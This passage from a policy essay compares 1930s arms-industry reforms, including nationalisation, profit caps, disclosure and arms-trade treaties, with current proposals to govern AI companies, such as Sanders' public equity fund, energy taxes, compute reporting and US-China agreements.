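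Garraud finds that the forty-hour week, another reform of 1936, also slowed arms production. That law applied to private companies too, so critics can't fairly blame nationalisation for all the delay. Even so, a country that reorganises its arms industry while a stronger rival is rearming takes a serious risk.

### Proposals to take over AI companies

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed making the largest American AI companies give half their shares to a public fund. Tom's Hardware reported that he modeled the fund on Norway's and Alaska's oil funds. His bill would also make large companies separate their AI businesses from the rest. Quartz (2026) reported that he expected the companies to bear the losses if their value fell.

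Sanders mainly wanted to share the wealth from AI and give the public some control over the industry. His plan could reduce pressure for an AI race if the public's representatives used their power to slow development. It could also increase that pressure, because a government that owned half of OpenAI would lose money by signing a treaty that limited what OpenAI could build. The government would also have a new reason to help the company find customers.

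Schneier and Sanders (2026) make a similar objection in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, arguing that public ownership would entangle the companies' profits and valuations with the public interest. (The second author is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.) They think AI companies that are willing to give up shares expect to get more back through favourable policies. They would prefer publicly developed AI and taxes on the energy AI uses.

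The plan also faces a legal obstacle. The Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* valued a half share of the seven leading companies at about $2.5 trillion and noted that the constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. France did compensate the owners of its arms makers. In *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, Ma (2026) reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also warned that the plan could lead to nationalisation.

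In June The Next Web (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass because Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats have since won control, but Trump could veto the bill. He has also talked about a government stake, though probably on easier terms for the companies. Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, warned other technology leaders that people who wanted to nationalise the leading developers had the momentum, according to Fortune (2026).

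Some critics want to go further than Sanders. A writer for Gizmodo prefers outright nationalisation and argues that the government's stake in Intel makes it harder to object to this in principle. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Ackerman (2026) wants the government to use the Defense Production Act to seize AI companies without paying their owners. He regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction.

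That law mainly lets a president put defence orders ahead of others and help finance production, so a court might well reject a takeover based on it. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

If the government succeeded in seizing a leading AI developer, it would, like the French Air Ministry, have few people who could run it, so it would probably have to keep many of the existing managers and researchers. The researchers could still leave for a foreign company or a new one, whereas Schneider could not take a gun factory away after the state expropriated it.

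Nationalisation would also give more power to officials who may want fewer limits than the companies do. Pete Hegseth had to threaten Anthropic with the Defense Production Act over its limits on military use of Claude. A government that owned the company could have removed those limits itself.

The "Manhattan Project-like program" that a congressional commission recommended would have the same weakness. It might end commercial competition between American developers, especially if it absorbed them, but its purpose would be to reach AGI before China. A smaller public project of the kind Schneier and Sanders favour would alarm Beijing less. It could also give officials their own expertise, so they would rely less on the companies' account of what AI can do.

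### Limits on profits

A profit limit leaves arms factories in private hands but is meant to make arms orders less profitable. The Vinson-Trammell Act of March 1934, which authorised a large American naval programme, capped profits on most contracts for warships and naval aircraft at 10 percent of the contract price. Companies had to pay any profit above that to the Treasury.

Because the cap was a share of the price, it gave companies a reason to let costs rise. If a ship cost $9 million to build, the company could charge $10 million and keep $1 million, but if the cost doubled to $18 million, it could charge $20 million and keep $2 million. The cap also applied to each contract separately, so a company could still double its profit by winning twice as many.

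A limit that did reduce prices would save public money, but a navy might spend the savings on more ships. To discourage companies from lobbying for a larger fleet, the limit would have to make extra orders barely worth winning, and companies might then refuse to expand when the government needed them to. In 1940, manufacturers were reluctant to sign defence contracts on the existing terms, and Congress suspended the limit and introduced an excess-profits tax on companies generally.

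Other governments used different methods. France imposed a special 20 percent tax in 1935 on profits from contracts with its three defence ministries. Britain rejected a fixed limit and relied on inspecting contractors' costs. In March 1937 a parliamentary committee judged that these methods had so far prevented profiteering, according to the government's reply in the League papers. But the warship builders' secret ring was still fixing prices. To limit profits effectively, a government needs accurate information about costs. Britain taxed excess profits at 60 percent when war began in 1939, and at 100 percent from 1940.

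In 2019 OpenAI voluntarily capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Someone who put in $10 million could still make $1 billion, so the cap left plenty of reason to race. The company dropped the cap in 2025 and gave investors ordinary shares, which made it easier to raise the large sums it needed.

More recent proposals would share the gains after companies make them. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had suggested a voluntary public wealth fund and that Dario Amodei had raised the idea of a basic income funded by taxes on AI companies. Senator Sanders dismissed an offer of 5 percent of profits as an attempt to buy off the public. These plans would probably do little to slow development. A profits tax takes nothing from a company that is spending too heavily on getting ahead to make a profit, and OpenAI and Anthropic both lost money in the third quarter of 2026.

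A company would pay the energy tax that Schneier and Sanders support whether or not it made a profit, and each additional data centre would cost more to run. In Richardson's equations, this would strengthen restraint, *a*, at least in the country that imposed the tax. Companies might build data centres in other countries instead, and a government that feared falling behind China would be tempted to exempt them.

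### Publishing what companies do

Publicity can make it harder to exaggerate a rival's strength or lobby in secret. From the mid-1920s the League of Nations published a statistical yearbook of the arms trade, based on figures from governments. It left out warships and covered exports more than production, so a similar yearbook in 1908 would not have shown Britain how many battleships Germany was building. A trustworthy exchange of construction schedules would have been far more useful, and the Admiralty might not have had to depend on a Vickers director's trip to Danzig.

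Some governments now require model developers to report on their largest projects. President Biden's 2023 order required American developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, until Trump revoked it. The European Union imposes extra duties, including notification, above a threshold of 10^25. Such reports can help officials check claims about how fast AI is advancing, but they reveal little about what a rival government is doing. A threshold based on computing power can also miss a model that becomes dangerous through better methods. The League's yearbook was similarly limited because it covered the weapons that were easiest to count.

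Lobbying disclosure has gaps too. American law requires paid lobbyists to register and report their income and the subjects they work on, which should make it harder to hide payments for contacts with officials. But briefing journalists does not normally count as lobbying, so much of William Shearer's work at Geneva could have gone unreported under these rules.

Disclosure also can't do much about people who move between companies and the government. The Royal Commission recommended that officers should need a minister's approval before joining an arms firm, and the British government replied that the question needed further study. A similar rule would not have covered the four technology executives who joined the army reserve in 2025, because they moved in the other direction.

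### Treaties without enough members

Besides requiring licensing, the 1925 convention on the arms traffic would have committed governments to publish information about their arms exports. It never took effect, but it influenced national law. France copied the convention's list of war material in 1935, and in 1937 the United States told the League that its own legislation would allow it to comply with practically all the convention's provisions.

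By then, American officials had proposed broader rules that also covered the manufacture of arms in private and state factories. The British Royal Commission thought these rules could be the basis for an agreement. The British government accepted their principles but wanted amendments, and by 1937 it saw little use in pursuing one part of the armaments problem separately. It was willing to begin with an agreement to publish defence spending, if the principal powers accepted it.

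They were unlikely to do so. When the League asked governments in October 1937 what they were doing to supervise the arms trade, it published replies from nineteen the following March, none of them from Germany, Italy or Japan. Hungary answered that it would not take part as long as other countries denied it equal rights in armaments. Ecuador reported that it had no arms factories to supervise. Private companies had helped weaken the earlier convention, but by then the larger obstacle was that the most dangerous governments did not want to be bound.

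Current international agreements on AI have a comparable gap. The Council of Europe's AI convention, opened for signature in 2024, excludes national defence. The United States and China have no agreement that limits the development of advanced models. A treaty without either of them would restrain only the countries that matter less.

An agreement between the United States and China would have one advantage over the arms treaties of the 1920s, which is that inspectors could count new AI chips more easily than rifles. Dozens of companies in many countries could make rifles and field guns, but very few can make the most advanced AI chips, and they depend on a small number of equipment suppliers. This advantage will shrink as Huawei and other Chinese companies improve, and American chip controls may weaken it further if they encourage China to build a separate supply chain.
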